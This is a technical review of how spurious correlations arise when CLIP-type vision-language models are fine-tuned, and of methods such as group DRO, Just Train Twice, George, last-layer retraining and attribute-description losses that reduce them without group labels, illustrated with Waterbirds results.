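# Mitigating spurious correlations when fine-tuning vision-language models without group annotations

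## Spurious correlations and how image-text models are fine-tuned

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text together. Models such as CLIP convert an image and a sentence into vectors of the same length and compare them, so they can classify images given only the names of the classes. Researchers often fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of images and text from their own field. Suppose that nearly every butterfly in that collection sits on a flower. The model can then lower its training error by using flowers to identify butterflies, but it will make mistakes when either appears without the other.

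The flower is a spurious attribute, a visual feature that co-occurs with a class in the training data but is not part of what defines the class. The older remedies need group annotations, which record whether the feature is present in each training image and which fine-tuning data usually lack. Collecting these annotations costs money and requires already knowing which feature misleads the model.

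### How CLIP matches images with text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. An image encoder (a convolutional ResNet or a Vision Transformer) turns an image into a feature vector, and a text encoder (a Transformer) does the same for text. The model then multiplies each vector by a learned matrix, which projects it linearly into a shared embedding space where the two can be compared, and rescales the result to length one. The inner product of an image embedding and a text embedding is therefore the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way.

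Training proceeds in batches of $N$ image-text pairs. A batch allows $N \times N$ possible pairings, of which $N$ are real and $N^2-N$ are wrong. The CLIP loss rewards high similarity for the real ones relative to the wrong ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{u_k\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

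Here $u_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th image, $v_i$ is the embedding of its text, and $k$ runs over the whole batch. The first fraction is the probability the model gives the correct text for image $i$, out of all $N$ texts. The second is the probability it gives the correct image for text $i$. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that training adjusts along with the weights, and it controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and kept it from falling below 0.01. A text with similarity 0.30 gets about twice the probability of a text with similarity 0.25 when $\tau$ is 0.07, and almost 150 times the probability when $\tau$ is 0.01.

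The model can lower this loss by using any image feature that distinguishes the image's own text from the other texts in the batch, whether or not that feature belongs to the object described. If a butterfly always appears on a flower, the model can use the flower as effectively as the wings.

Zero-shot classification needs no further training. A user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", embeds these sentences and the image, and picks the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the image embedding. The sentence embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier, without being fitted to labelled images. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard 1,000-class benchmark, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Using the template above instead of the bare class name improved accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging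 over 80 templates added another 3.5.

### Why people fine-tune, and which parts they train

Zero-shot CLIP was much weaker on specialised tasks, which is the usual reason to fine-tune it. Radford and colleagues list satellite images, lymph node tumours, German traffic signs and counting objects among its poor results. *RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier projects that fine-tuned CLIP on chest X-rays with physicians' reports, pathology images with text, and product photographs with captions from fashion retailers. Such datasets can be small, and so less varied than web-scale data, which will contain butterflies on leaves, on hands and in glass cases. A small collection may show them only on flowers, and a model can then fit the training data as well by recognising the flower as by recognising the wings.

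If the new data consist of images and captions, training can simply continue with the CLIP loss; this is contrastive fine-tuning. If they consist of images and class labels, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, show the usual workaround, which is to write the labels into templates and treat the results as captions. (With only two classes this is slightly odd, since many of the "wrong" captions in a batch then name the right class.) The other common choice is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, which is ordinary supervised training on the average loss:

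$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th of $n$ images and its class label, and $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong predictions.

Whichever loss they choose, people also have to decide which weights may move:

- **The whole model.** Both encoders and both projections change. This gives the most freedom and takes the most computing power, and it puts the most pre-trained knowledge at risk.
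- **The image encoder.** Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, unfreeze the image encoder to make its embeddings less sensitive to backgrounds. Class names keep their old embeddings, so zero-shot classification still works only if the images stay close to them.
- **The projection layers.** Yang, Nushi and colleagues freeze both encoders and train only the matrices that lead into the shared space. In their preliminary experiments this was cheaper and also gave better overall and worst-case accuracy than training the encoders.
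- **An adapter or a classifier head.** A small network or a single linear layer sits on top of the frozen image encoder and learns the task from class labels.
- **The text prompt.** Learned vectors replace the words around the class name. The image embeddings stay exactly where they were, and only the points of comparison move.

Freezing the image encoder limits what a remedy can do, because whatever the encoder recorded about the background remains in its output, and training can only change how much weight that information gets. Changing the weight may be enough. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2023) compared 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets and also tested rebalancing the training data separately for the feature extractor and for the classifier on top of it. On datasets with spurious correlations, rebalancing helped a great deal when applied to the classifier but not when applied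 to the feature extractor. The models were ordinary image or text classifiers, so it is only a reasonable guess that the result carries over to CLIP.

### Groups, and the two ways to fail

A group is the set of images that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They used pixel-level masks to cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, and the two backgrounds make four groups. In the training set, they deliberately put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so they know that the background is the spurious attribute.

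Varma and colleagues spell out how a learned correlation shows up in errors. A model that has tied flowers to butterflies will miss butterflies without flowers. It will also take other animals for butterflies when flowers are present. In Waterbirds the corresponding images are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Yang, Nushi and colleagues give the number of training images in each group, and also the accuracy of two pre-trained CLIP models before any fine-tuning:

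| Group | Training images | CLIP with ResNet-50 | CLIP with ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 91.6% | 55.6% |

The ResNet model behaves much as the theory predicts, with accuracy falling by 30 to 50 points in either class when the background changes. The larger Vision Transformer fits the theory less well. It does badly on waterbirds on land, but it also gets only 55.6% of waterbirds on water right, so a good part of its problem seems to be a general tendency to answer "landbird". A low score in one group is evidence of a spurious correlation only if the model scores higher on the same class against its usual background.

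Training on the average loss does not discourage the shortcut because so few training images contradict it. A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water backgrounds and "landbird" for land backgrounds gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95.0%), but it gets all 240 minority images wrong. The rule is more accurate on land backgrounds, where 98.4% of training images show landbirds, than on water backgrounds, where 85.2% show waterbirds. A model that misclassified all 56 waterbirds on land but classified every other training image correctly would still have a training accuracy of 98.8%.

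Natural data contain such patterns as well. Yang, Nushi and colleagues found that CLIP with a ResNet-50 recognised 100% of the baby pacifiers in ImageNet's validation images when a baby was in the picture, but only 30.8% when there was no baby. It mostly confused them with water bottles. But a model does not necessarily rely on a correlation in a dataset. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, few of the blond people are men, and classifiers trained on it tend to fail on blond men, but pre-trained CLIP did not. Nor is every feature that a model relies on spurious. A model that misses taxis when they are not yellow relies too heavily on colour, but yellow is part of many people's idea of a taxi, so somebody has to decide whether to count it as spurious.

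### Worst-group accuracy and two kinds of average

Since the overall score hides these failures, researchers report worst-group accuracy. With $D_g$ for the test images in group $g$ and $|D_g|$ for their number,

$$\text{Acc}_g = \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(x)=y\big], \qquad \text{WGA} = \min_{g}\ \text{Acc}_g$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero. The two CLIP models in the table score 44.9% and 34.0%. Newer pre-training has not made the problem go away: Zaazou and Thomas measured 51.3% for a smaller Vision Transformer CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2, a more recent model whose loss judges each image-text pair separately, with a sigmoid function, instead of making the texts in a batch compete.

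Averages need more care, because the Waterbirds test set does not have the proportions of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so that the rare groups contain enough images to measure. To recover the accuracy one would see on data like the training data, they weight each group by its training size:

$$\text{Adjusted average} = \sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g$$

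with $n_g$ training images in group $g$ and $n$ in total. For the ResNet model this gives 90.8%. Equal weights for the four groups would give 72.2%, from the same predictions. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) lists the equal-weight average as a measure in its own right. Unhelpfully, Yang, Zhang and colleagues use the name "adjusted accuracy" for accuracy on a group-balanced dataset, which is nearly the opposite of the training-weighted figure. So the average of 74.5% that Zaazou and Thomas report for CLIP on balanced test data does not mean that their model is much worse than one with an adjusted average of 90.8%.

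### What "without group annotations" can mean

The phrase "without group annotations" covers several different situations. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses no group labels on the training images, but it tunes its settings on a small validation set that has them. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) reports results both for this case and for the case with no group labels at all. The distinction matters a lot because every training run produces many candidate models, and group labels on the validation set can help in choosing one.

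Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* that selecting models by average validation accuracy can favor those that exploit a spurious correlation, because a validation set split off from the training data contains the same correlation. Early stopping makes this worse. When they trained a ResNet-34 on Waterbirds, accuracy on the minority images kept rising for a while as accuracy on the majority images and the overall average dipped. A rule that stops training when the average falls would have stopped just as the model was unlearning the shortcut. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) compares published methods on CelebA when models are selected without group labels, and many of the methods that infer groups do worse than plain ERM.

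Other selection rules can recover part of the loss. On six datasets, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below that of the best possible choice, while stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst *class* reduced the gap to 1.8 points. The worst-class rule needs class labels but no group labels. However, it can select a model that relies on a spurious correlation. In the Waterbirds training data, classifying by background alone gets 95.0% of landbirds and 95.0% of waterbirds right, so worst-class accuracy would also be high on a validation set with the same skew. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) instead splits the validation set into inferred groups and picks the model that does best on the worst of them, which works to the extent that the inferred groups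 resemble the real ones.

Fine-tuning data with captions but no class labels provides even less information. Varma and colleagues assume that the fine-tuning set contains images and free text without class or group labels, and that only a separate validation set has class labels. The table compares their assumptions with those of three other methods, including group DRO, which trains on the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss.

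| Method | Class labels in training | Group labels in training | Group labels to choose the model | Group labels in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Just Train Twice* | yes | no | yes | yes |
| TAB (Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues) | yes | no | no | yes |
| RaVL (Varma and colleagues) | no, captions only | no | no | yes |

The last column is the same throughout because worst-group accuracy is a minimum over groups, and computing it requires knowing which group each test image belongs to. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on unlabelled scans with one of these methods could not tell from those scans whether the method had worked. Labelling a test set takes less effort than labelling the training data, but the effort still depends on how rare the smallest groups are. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training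 set, and at that rate someone drawing images at random would have to look through about 4,300 to find 50 waterbirds on land.

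## 2019 to 2022: Robust training with group labels, and the first substitutes for them

Most of the ideas later applied to vision-language models come from work on image classifiers, typically a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on class labels. That work began with a method that needs a group label on every training image. Researchers then looked for ways to get the same benefit with fewer group labels.

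### Training on the worst group's loss

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average in the ERM objective with a maximum. Sagawa and colleagues take the average loss of each group separately and look for the weights $\theta$ that make the largest of these averages as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

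where $g_i$ is the group of image $i$ and $n_g$ is again the size of group $g$. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land now matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. Classifying by background alone therefore gives a high loss under this objective, however well it works on the rest.

An obvious way to train would be to find the worst group at each step and update the model on that group alone, but this can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for every group, with the weights summing to one, and repeat three steps:

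1. Pick a group at random, each with equal probability, and draw a training image from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the image and $\eta$ is a step size, then rescale all the weights to sum to one.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the image's loss, scaled by the group's new weight.

With a step size of 0.01, an image with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight by about 2% before rescaling. Weight therefore builds up slowly on groups whose loss stays high. Training takes less than 5% longer than with ERM.

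The objective does little by itself when the network is large enough to fit every training image. Once all the training losses are close to zero, the largest group average is close to zero as well, and there is nothing left for group DRO to correct. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, ERM and group DRO both ended with a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. (On Waterbirds group DRO did help somewhat even then, with 76.9% against 60.0%.)

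Strong regularisation prevents this perfect fit. Sagawa and colleagues raised the usual penalty on large network weights by a factor of 1,000 for CelebA and 10,000 for Waterbirds. The network then misclassifies some training images, and the training objective determines which ones. With ERM the errors fall heavily on the rare group, and group DRO prevents this. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% with ERM and 86.7% with group DRO. Stopping after a single pass through the data worked about as well as the stronger penalty. Without group DRO, strong regularisation reduced worst-group accuracy, which fell from 60.0% to 21.3% for ERM on Waterbirds.

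The model still overfits small groups more than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. After they tuned all these settings using validation group labels, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ERM. The adjusted average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

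Much of that gain comes from balance. Sampling the four groups equally often and training on the average loss gave 88.0%, although the same method did worse than ERM on a language task. Group DRO also helped when the groups were badly specified, which is encouraging for anyone without exact labels. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with "wearing lipstick", added four irrelevant attributes, and trained on the resulting 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, lower than with the right labels but more than double the ERM figure.

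### Upweighting the errors of a first model

If rough groups are good enough, a model's own mistakes might supply them. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the images of each digit had the colour assigned to that digit. A network trained to recognise the digit scored only 50.3% on test images whose colours were independent of the digits, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on uncorrelated data. When they trained a network to recognise the colour instead, the correlation barely reduced accuracy. They concluded that a correlation does harm when the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the class. In those cases, the loss during training falls first on images that fit the correlation and only later on the exceptions.

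Learning from Failure uses this time lag by training two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased. Its loss is the generalised cross-entropy,

$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1-p_y^{\gamma}}{\gamma},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and $\gamma$ is set to 0.7. The gradient of this loss equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\gamma}$. An image that the network already gets right with probability 0.9 therefore counts with a factor of 0.93, and one at 0.1 with a factor of only 0.20, so the network keeps learning from the easy images and neglects the exceptions. The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but with each image weighted by

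$$W(x)=\frac{\text{CE}_{\text{biased}}(x)}{\text{CE}_{\text{biased}}(x)+\text{CE}_{\text{second}}(x)}.$$

If the biased network has a loss of 3 on an image of a blond man and the second network has a loss of 1, the image gets a weight of 0.75. The deliberate bias was essential. When the first network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy on the coloured digits dropped from 74.0% to 49.9%, about the same as with no mitigation.

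On CelebA, Nam and colleagues raised accuracy on the images that contradict the correlation from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%. The 81.2% is an average over blond men and non-blond women, so accuracy may be lower for one of the two groups. *Just Train Twice* reports that, in separate runs, the same method reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.2% on CelebA and 78.0% on Waterbirds.

Just Train Twice drops the paired training. It trains a classifier with ERM for a limited number of passes, collects the training images that this classifier gets wrong, and then trains a new classifier on the training data with each of those images repeated many times. The first stage has to stop early because a network that fits all its training data makes no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, the best settings were 60 passes and 100 copies, which raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, from 72.6% for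 ERM.

The collected errors are only a rough stand-in for the rare groups. They included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but those made up only 19.1% of the set. The published rates imply that just over half of the set was waterbirds on water, for which the background is a helpful clue. These images were there because waterbirds of any kind are less common than landbirds in the training data. They were still useful, since removing them lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the full set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. So the method seems to work mostly by rebalancing groups and classes, and it matters little which individual images the first model got wrong.

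Both methods need a class label for every training image because they find errors by comparing predictions with those labels. Both also depend heavily on validation group labels for tuning. Just Train Twice fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds when tuned for average accuracy instead, below ordinary ERM tuned with the group labels. A validation set of 119 labelled images was enough to reach 86.9%, but half that number gave 76.0%. Project-Probe-Aggregate later refined the error-based approach for vision-language models.

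### Clustering embeddings within a class

A model's errors depend on when training stops, but its internal features may separate the groups more directly. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) argue for this in *No Subclass Left Behind*. A classifier's prediction depends only on its features, so if waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water had the same distribution of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A large gap in accuracy therefore implies that the features differ, which gives clustering at least a chance of finding the groups.

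Their method, George, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier with ERM and record the features that enter its last layer for every training image.
2. Compress these features with UMAP, a technique that maps long vectors to short ones while keeping neighbours close together.
3. Cluster the images of each class separately. Standard methods such as k-means often missed small clusters, which are the ones that matter here, so George splits the data more finely and then filters out clusters that look arbitrary. An automatic score of how well separated the clusters are sets their number.
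4. Train a new classifier with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keep the version with the highest accuracy on the worst validation cluster.

George reached 76.2% on Waterbirds, against 63.3% for ERM. This is well below Just Train Twice, but George used no group labels, even for validation. Sohoni and colleagues had weighted the validation set to match the skewed training data. When they left it balanced, still without using its group labels, George rose to 83.3%. Collecting a more varied validation set may therefore help a good deal, even without labelling its groups.

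George's weak point is the quality of the features it clusters. On CelebA, the cluster that best matched blond men contained only about 14% blond men, and George's worst-group accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 89.3% for group DRO with true labels. Clustering the embeddings of BiT, an image model pre-trained on far more data, raised the share to 93% and worst-group accuracy to 87.3%. But BiT embeddings did worse than the classifier's own features on the other datasets, and George had no automatic way to choose between them. Later work on finding misleading image regions used George as a baseline.

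### Retraining only the last layer

All the methods so far retrain the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argued that this is often unnecessary because the network has already learned what a bird looks like. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, slightly below the 95.5% of a network trained on images without backgrounds. For a network trained without any minority-group images, replacing the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

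A classifier that is accurate on grey backgrounds may still be misled by real ones, so they also ran a more direct test. They built images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half, and trained a network to classify the object on data where the digit was spuriously correlated with its class. They then fitted a new linear classifier to the network's features, using balanced data with both halves visible. For two of the three kinds of image, this gave high worst-group accuracy even when the original network had scored 0%. It failed for the hardest pairing, digits above photographs of cars and trucks, when the correlation in training was perfect.

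Deep Feature Reweighting turns this test into a remedy. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the method as training a network with ERM, freezing everything except the last layer, and refitting that layer by logistic regression on a small set in which all groups are equally common. A feature that encodes water no longer predicts the class in such a set, so the regression should give it little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Deep Feature Reweighting matches or beats the best earlier methods on standard benchmarks, and that refitting the last layer of large ImageNet models takes minutes on one GPU. The balanced set should contain images the network has not trained on, because reusing training images worked less well.

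Deep Feature Reweighting needs few group labels, but it fits the classifier to the group-labelled images, whereas Just Train Twice uses such images only to choose settings. Deep Feature Reweighting also cannot recover information that the network discards before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes this way. They fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

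### Contrastive adapters on frozen CLIP embeddings

The case for freezing the encoder is much stronger for a model like CLIP, which is expensive and risky to retrain. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022), by Zhang and Ré, extended work on group robustness to this setting. Its adapter maps each image embedding from the frozen encoder to a new embedding. By comparing pairs of embeddings, a contrastive loss can pull waterbirds on land towards waterbirds on water and push them away from landbirds on land. The encoder needs to process each image only once, and all later training uses the stored embeddings.

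The method needs no group labels on the training images, but it needs class labels to determine which images belong together. Like last-layer retraining, an adapter can rearrange the information in CLIP's embeddings but cannot add details of the bird that the encoder left out.

### What did not carry over to contrastive fine-tuning

Several of these methods lose a step they depend on when free text replaces class labels. Just Train Twice requires identifying which predictions are wrong. In contrastive fine-tuning, the closest equivalent to a wrong prediction is an image that matches another image's caption better than its own, but this depends on which captions are in the batch, and two captions may describe both images equally well. George clusters examples within each class. Without classes, the largest clusters in a mixed collection would probably separate butterflies from birds rather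 than butterflies on flowers from butterflies on leaves. Group DRO is difficult to apply even when groups are supplied, because an image's CLIP loss depends on the rest of the batch, so a group's average loss changes with the other examples in its images' batches.

The embedding space that images share with text creates a different problem. A bird classifier does not need the background, so a remedy can suppress it without hurting the task. But a vision-language model may also have to find pictures of flowers, or match a caption that mentions both a butterfly and the flower it sits on, and fine-tuning that removes flowers from the image embeddings breaks these uses. Refitting the last layer has a similar drawback. In zero-shot classification the text embeddings are the last layer, and a logistic regression that replaces them can predict only the classes it was fitted to.

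## 2023 to 2025: Describing the spurious attribute in words

Unlike earlier image classifiers, a CLIP-type model can compare an image with any sentence, including one about the background. Someone who suspects that flowers mislead the model can write the word "flower" once instead of marking every image that contains one. Researchers have used such descriptions in the training loss and to label images automatically. The results depend on whether anyone can name the attribute and whether the model matches that name to the right images.

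### Proposing attributes with an object detector

Yang and colleagues, whose choice to train only CLIP's projection layers came up earlier, published the first of these methods at the ICML conference in 2023. It starts with a search for attributes that might mislead the model:

1. An object detector called OWL-ViT, which can look for anything named in text, searches the fine-tuning images for possible attributes. The names come from Visual Genome, a large set of annotated photographs, minus any names that are themselves classes in the data.
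2. For each attribute $s$, Yang and colleagues compute the model's accuracy on images with the attribute and subtract its accuracy on images without it:

$$\delta(D,s)=\text{acc}(D\mid s=1)-\text{acc}(D\mid s=0)$$

3. They rank the attributes by this gap. On ImageNet they do so separately for each class, because the same object can mislead the model about one class and be harmless for another.
4. A person looks at the top of the list and decides which attributes are spurious and which belong to the class.

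The person judges each pairing of class and attribute once, which takes much less work than labelling images. For CLIP with a ResNet-50, the search turned up several pairings in ImageNet that nobody had reported before:

| Class | Class the model confuses it with | Spurious attribute | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | water bottle | baby | 62.1 |
| Can opener | letter opener | can | 45.2 |
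| Eraser | pencil case | hand | 18.5 |
| Whistle | padlock | ring | 15.2 |
| Pencil sharpener | pencil case | pencil | 8.4 |

A gap in accuracy can have causes other than a spurious correlation. For example, can openers photographed without a can may be rarer designs, which any model would find harder to recognize. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which measures how much CLIP's predictions depend on each region of an image, likewise found that dividing images by accuracy is not enough to diagnose sensitivity to backgrounds. The search also misses anything that is not an object, such as lighting or contrast. Yang and colleagues suggest adding such information from other sources to the test data.

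### Separating the attribute from the class

The second half of the method adds new terms to the CLIP loss. All of them have the same form. For an example $i$ in the batch, let $P_i$ be the examples that should end up close to it and $Q_i$ those that should end up far away. The loss for one close example $p$ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot a_p/\tau}}{\sum_{p'\in P_i}e^{a_i\cdot a_{p'}/\tau}+\sum_{q\in Q_i}e^{a_i\cdot a_q/\tau}}$$

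averaged over all $i$ and $p$, where the vectors $a$ are either all image embeddings or all text embeddings. The four added losses differ only in what they compare and how they form the two sets:

| Loss | Embeddings | Pulls together | Pushes apart | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive image loss, $\mathcal{L}_{vc}$ | images | same class | different classes | class labels |
| Contrastive language loss, $\mathcal{L}_{lc}$ | text | templates for the same class | templates for different classes | class names |
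| Spurious image loss, $\mathcal{L}_{vs}$ | images | same group | different groups | an attribute label for each image |
| Spurious language loss, $\mathcal{L}_{ls}$ | text | descriptions of the same group | descriptions of different groups | the name of the attribute |

The full objective adds all four losses to the CLIP loss with equal weight, but Yang and colleagues use only one of the two spurious losses at a time. Only the version with $\mathcal{L}_{ls}$ works without attribute labels on the training images.

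The paper defines the spurious losses in two slightly inconsistent ways. The formal definition groups all examples with the same spurious attribute, whatever their class, which would pull landbirds on water towards waterbirds on water. The accompanying explanation describes groups within a class, and the table above follows it. Even within a class, the spurious image loss pushes waterbirds on water away from waterbirds on land, whereas the contrastive image loss, like the contrastive adapters of the previous section, pulls them together. Plausibly, the two losses together let the embedding represent the bird and the background separately, so that neither serves as a proxy for the other. A model trained this way might still be able to find pictures of lakes, though Yang and colleagues tested only classification.

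With the encoders frozen, the two language losses can directly change only the text projection, and they affect the image embeddings indirectly through the CLIP loss that ties images to text. This may be why the contrastive image loss mattered. When Yang and colleagues removed it from the ResNet-50 version on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.5% to 75.1% with the spurious language loss and to 72.0% with the spurious image loss. Using all four added losses gave the highest worst-group accuracy, 78.2%, but made the model's explanation maps worse by a measure described below.

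### The gain depends on the comparison

Yang and colleagues state in their abstract that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 23% higher than with ERM for a ResNet-50 CLIP and 32% higher for a Vision Transformer CLIP, with the same average accuracy. The detailed results are less flattering:

| Training | ResNet-50, worst group | ResNet-50, adjusted average | ViT-L/14, worst group | ViT-L/14, adjusted average |
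|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained CLIP) | 44.9% | 90.8% | 34.0% | 88.5% |
| ERM | 54.4% | 93.5% | 58.1% | 96.8% |
| Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning | 77.1% | 81.3% | 89.7% | 97.2% |
| Group DRO | 73.7% | 83.3% | 90.8% | 94.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, language loss | 77.5% | 84.7% | 89.7% | 97.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, image loss | 77.5% | 83.2% | 90.5% | 96.9% |

Most of the improvement over ERM comes from ordinary contrastive fine-tuning, without any description of the background. The added losses improve worst-group accuracy over that baseline by 0.4 points on the ResNet-50. On the Vision Transformer, the version that needs an attribute label for every image improves it by 0.8 points, and the other version doesn't improve it. The claim about average accuracy holds for the Vision Transformer, but on the ResNet-50 the method scores 9 to 10 points below ERM, though 2 to 3 points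 above ordinary contrastive fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues also used group labels to decide when to stop training all these models, choosing the point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Someone without group labels could not use this method.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not always work this well, either. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that standard fine-tuning raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 41.6% to 70.2%. In a version of the dataset where every training bird appears on its usual background, fine-tuning reached only 48.8%, about the same as the 47.9% without training. Much of the gain on the usual training set evidently depends on the 240 images that break the pattern. The paper's own method, SupER, uses CLIP only to supply the concept of "bird", which cannot favour either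 class because both share it. SupER reached 84.4% on the usual training set and 79.7% on the fully correlated one.

### AIoU, a score for looking in the right place

If accuracy barely changes, the added losses might still alter which pixels the model uses. Yang and colleagues measure this with the adjusted intersection-over-union, or AIoU. They first use GradCAM, a technique that estimates how much each part of an image contributes to the score of a given class, and then compare the resulting map with a box around the object. With $M(r)$ the value of the map at position $r$, and $B(r)$ equal to 1 inside the box and 0 outside,

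$$\text{IoU}(M,B)=\frac{\sum_{r}\min\{M(r),\,B(r)\}}{\sum_{r}\max\{M(r),\,B(r)\}}$$

The usual overlap score requires a threshold that turns the map into a black-and-white shape, and the result depends heavily on where one puts it. The minimum and maximum make the threshold unnecessary. The adjustment then takes the other classes into account:

$$\text{AIoU}=\frac{\text{IoU}(M_y,B_y)}{\text{IoU}(M_y,B_y)+\max_{y'\neq y}\text{IoU}(M_{y'},B_y)}$$

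Here $M_y$ is the map for the correct class $y$, $B_y$ is the box around the object, and $y'$ runs over the wrong classes. A score of 0.5 means the map for the correct class and the map for the best-matching wrong class cover the object equally well. If the "landbird" map overlaps a landbird by 0.30 and the "waterbird" map by 0.10, AIoU is 0.75. Overlaps of 0.03 and 0.01 also give 0.75, so a high score does not guarantee that either map lies mainly on the bird.

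The worst group for the ResNet-50 was landbirds over water. AIoU on this group was 0.128 after ordinary contrastive fine-tuning and 0.139 after ERM, compared with 0.499 for Yang and colleagues' method with the language loss and 0.587 with the image loss. This difference is much clearer than the one in accuracy, but most of it disappears on the Vision Transformer, where ordinary contrastive fine-tuning scored 0.697 on its worst group and the two versions of the method scored 0.711 and 0.709.

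After ordinary contrastive fine-tuning, the ResNet-50's AIoU was about 0.1 for landbirds and about 0.9 for waterbirds, regardless of background. The bird's pixels seem to have counted as evidence for "waterbird" whatever the species. The average across the four groups, 0.510, hides this difference. With the image loss, the four scores ranged only from 0.587 to 0.715.

But the same fine-tuned ResNet-50 classified 77.1% of landbirds on water correctly. It may have been right for the wrong reasons, as Yang and colleagues would argue, or GradCAM may poorly reflect how the model decides. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GradCAM maps may not match the model's attention exactly. AIoU is therefore supporting evidence, and it would be more convincing if it predicted accuracy on another shifted test set.

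### Pacifiers and can openers

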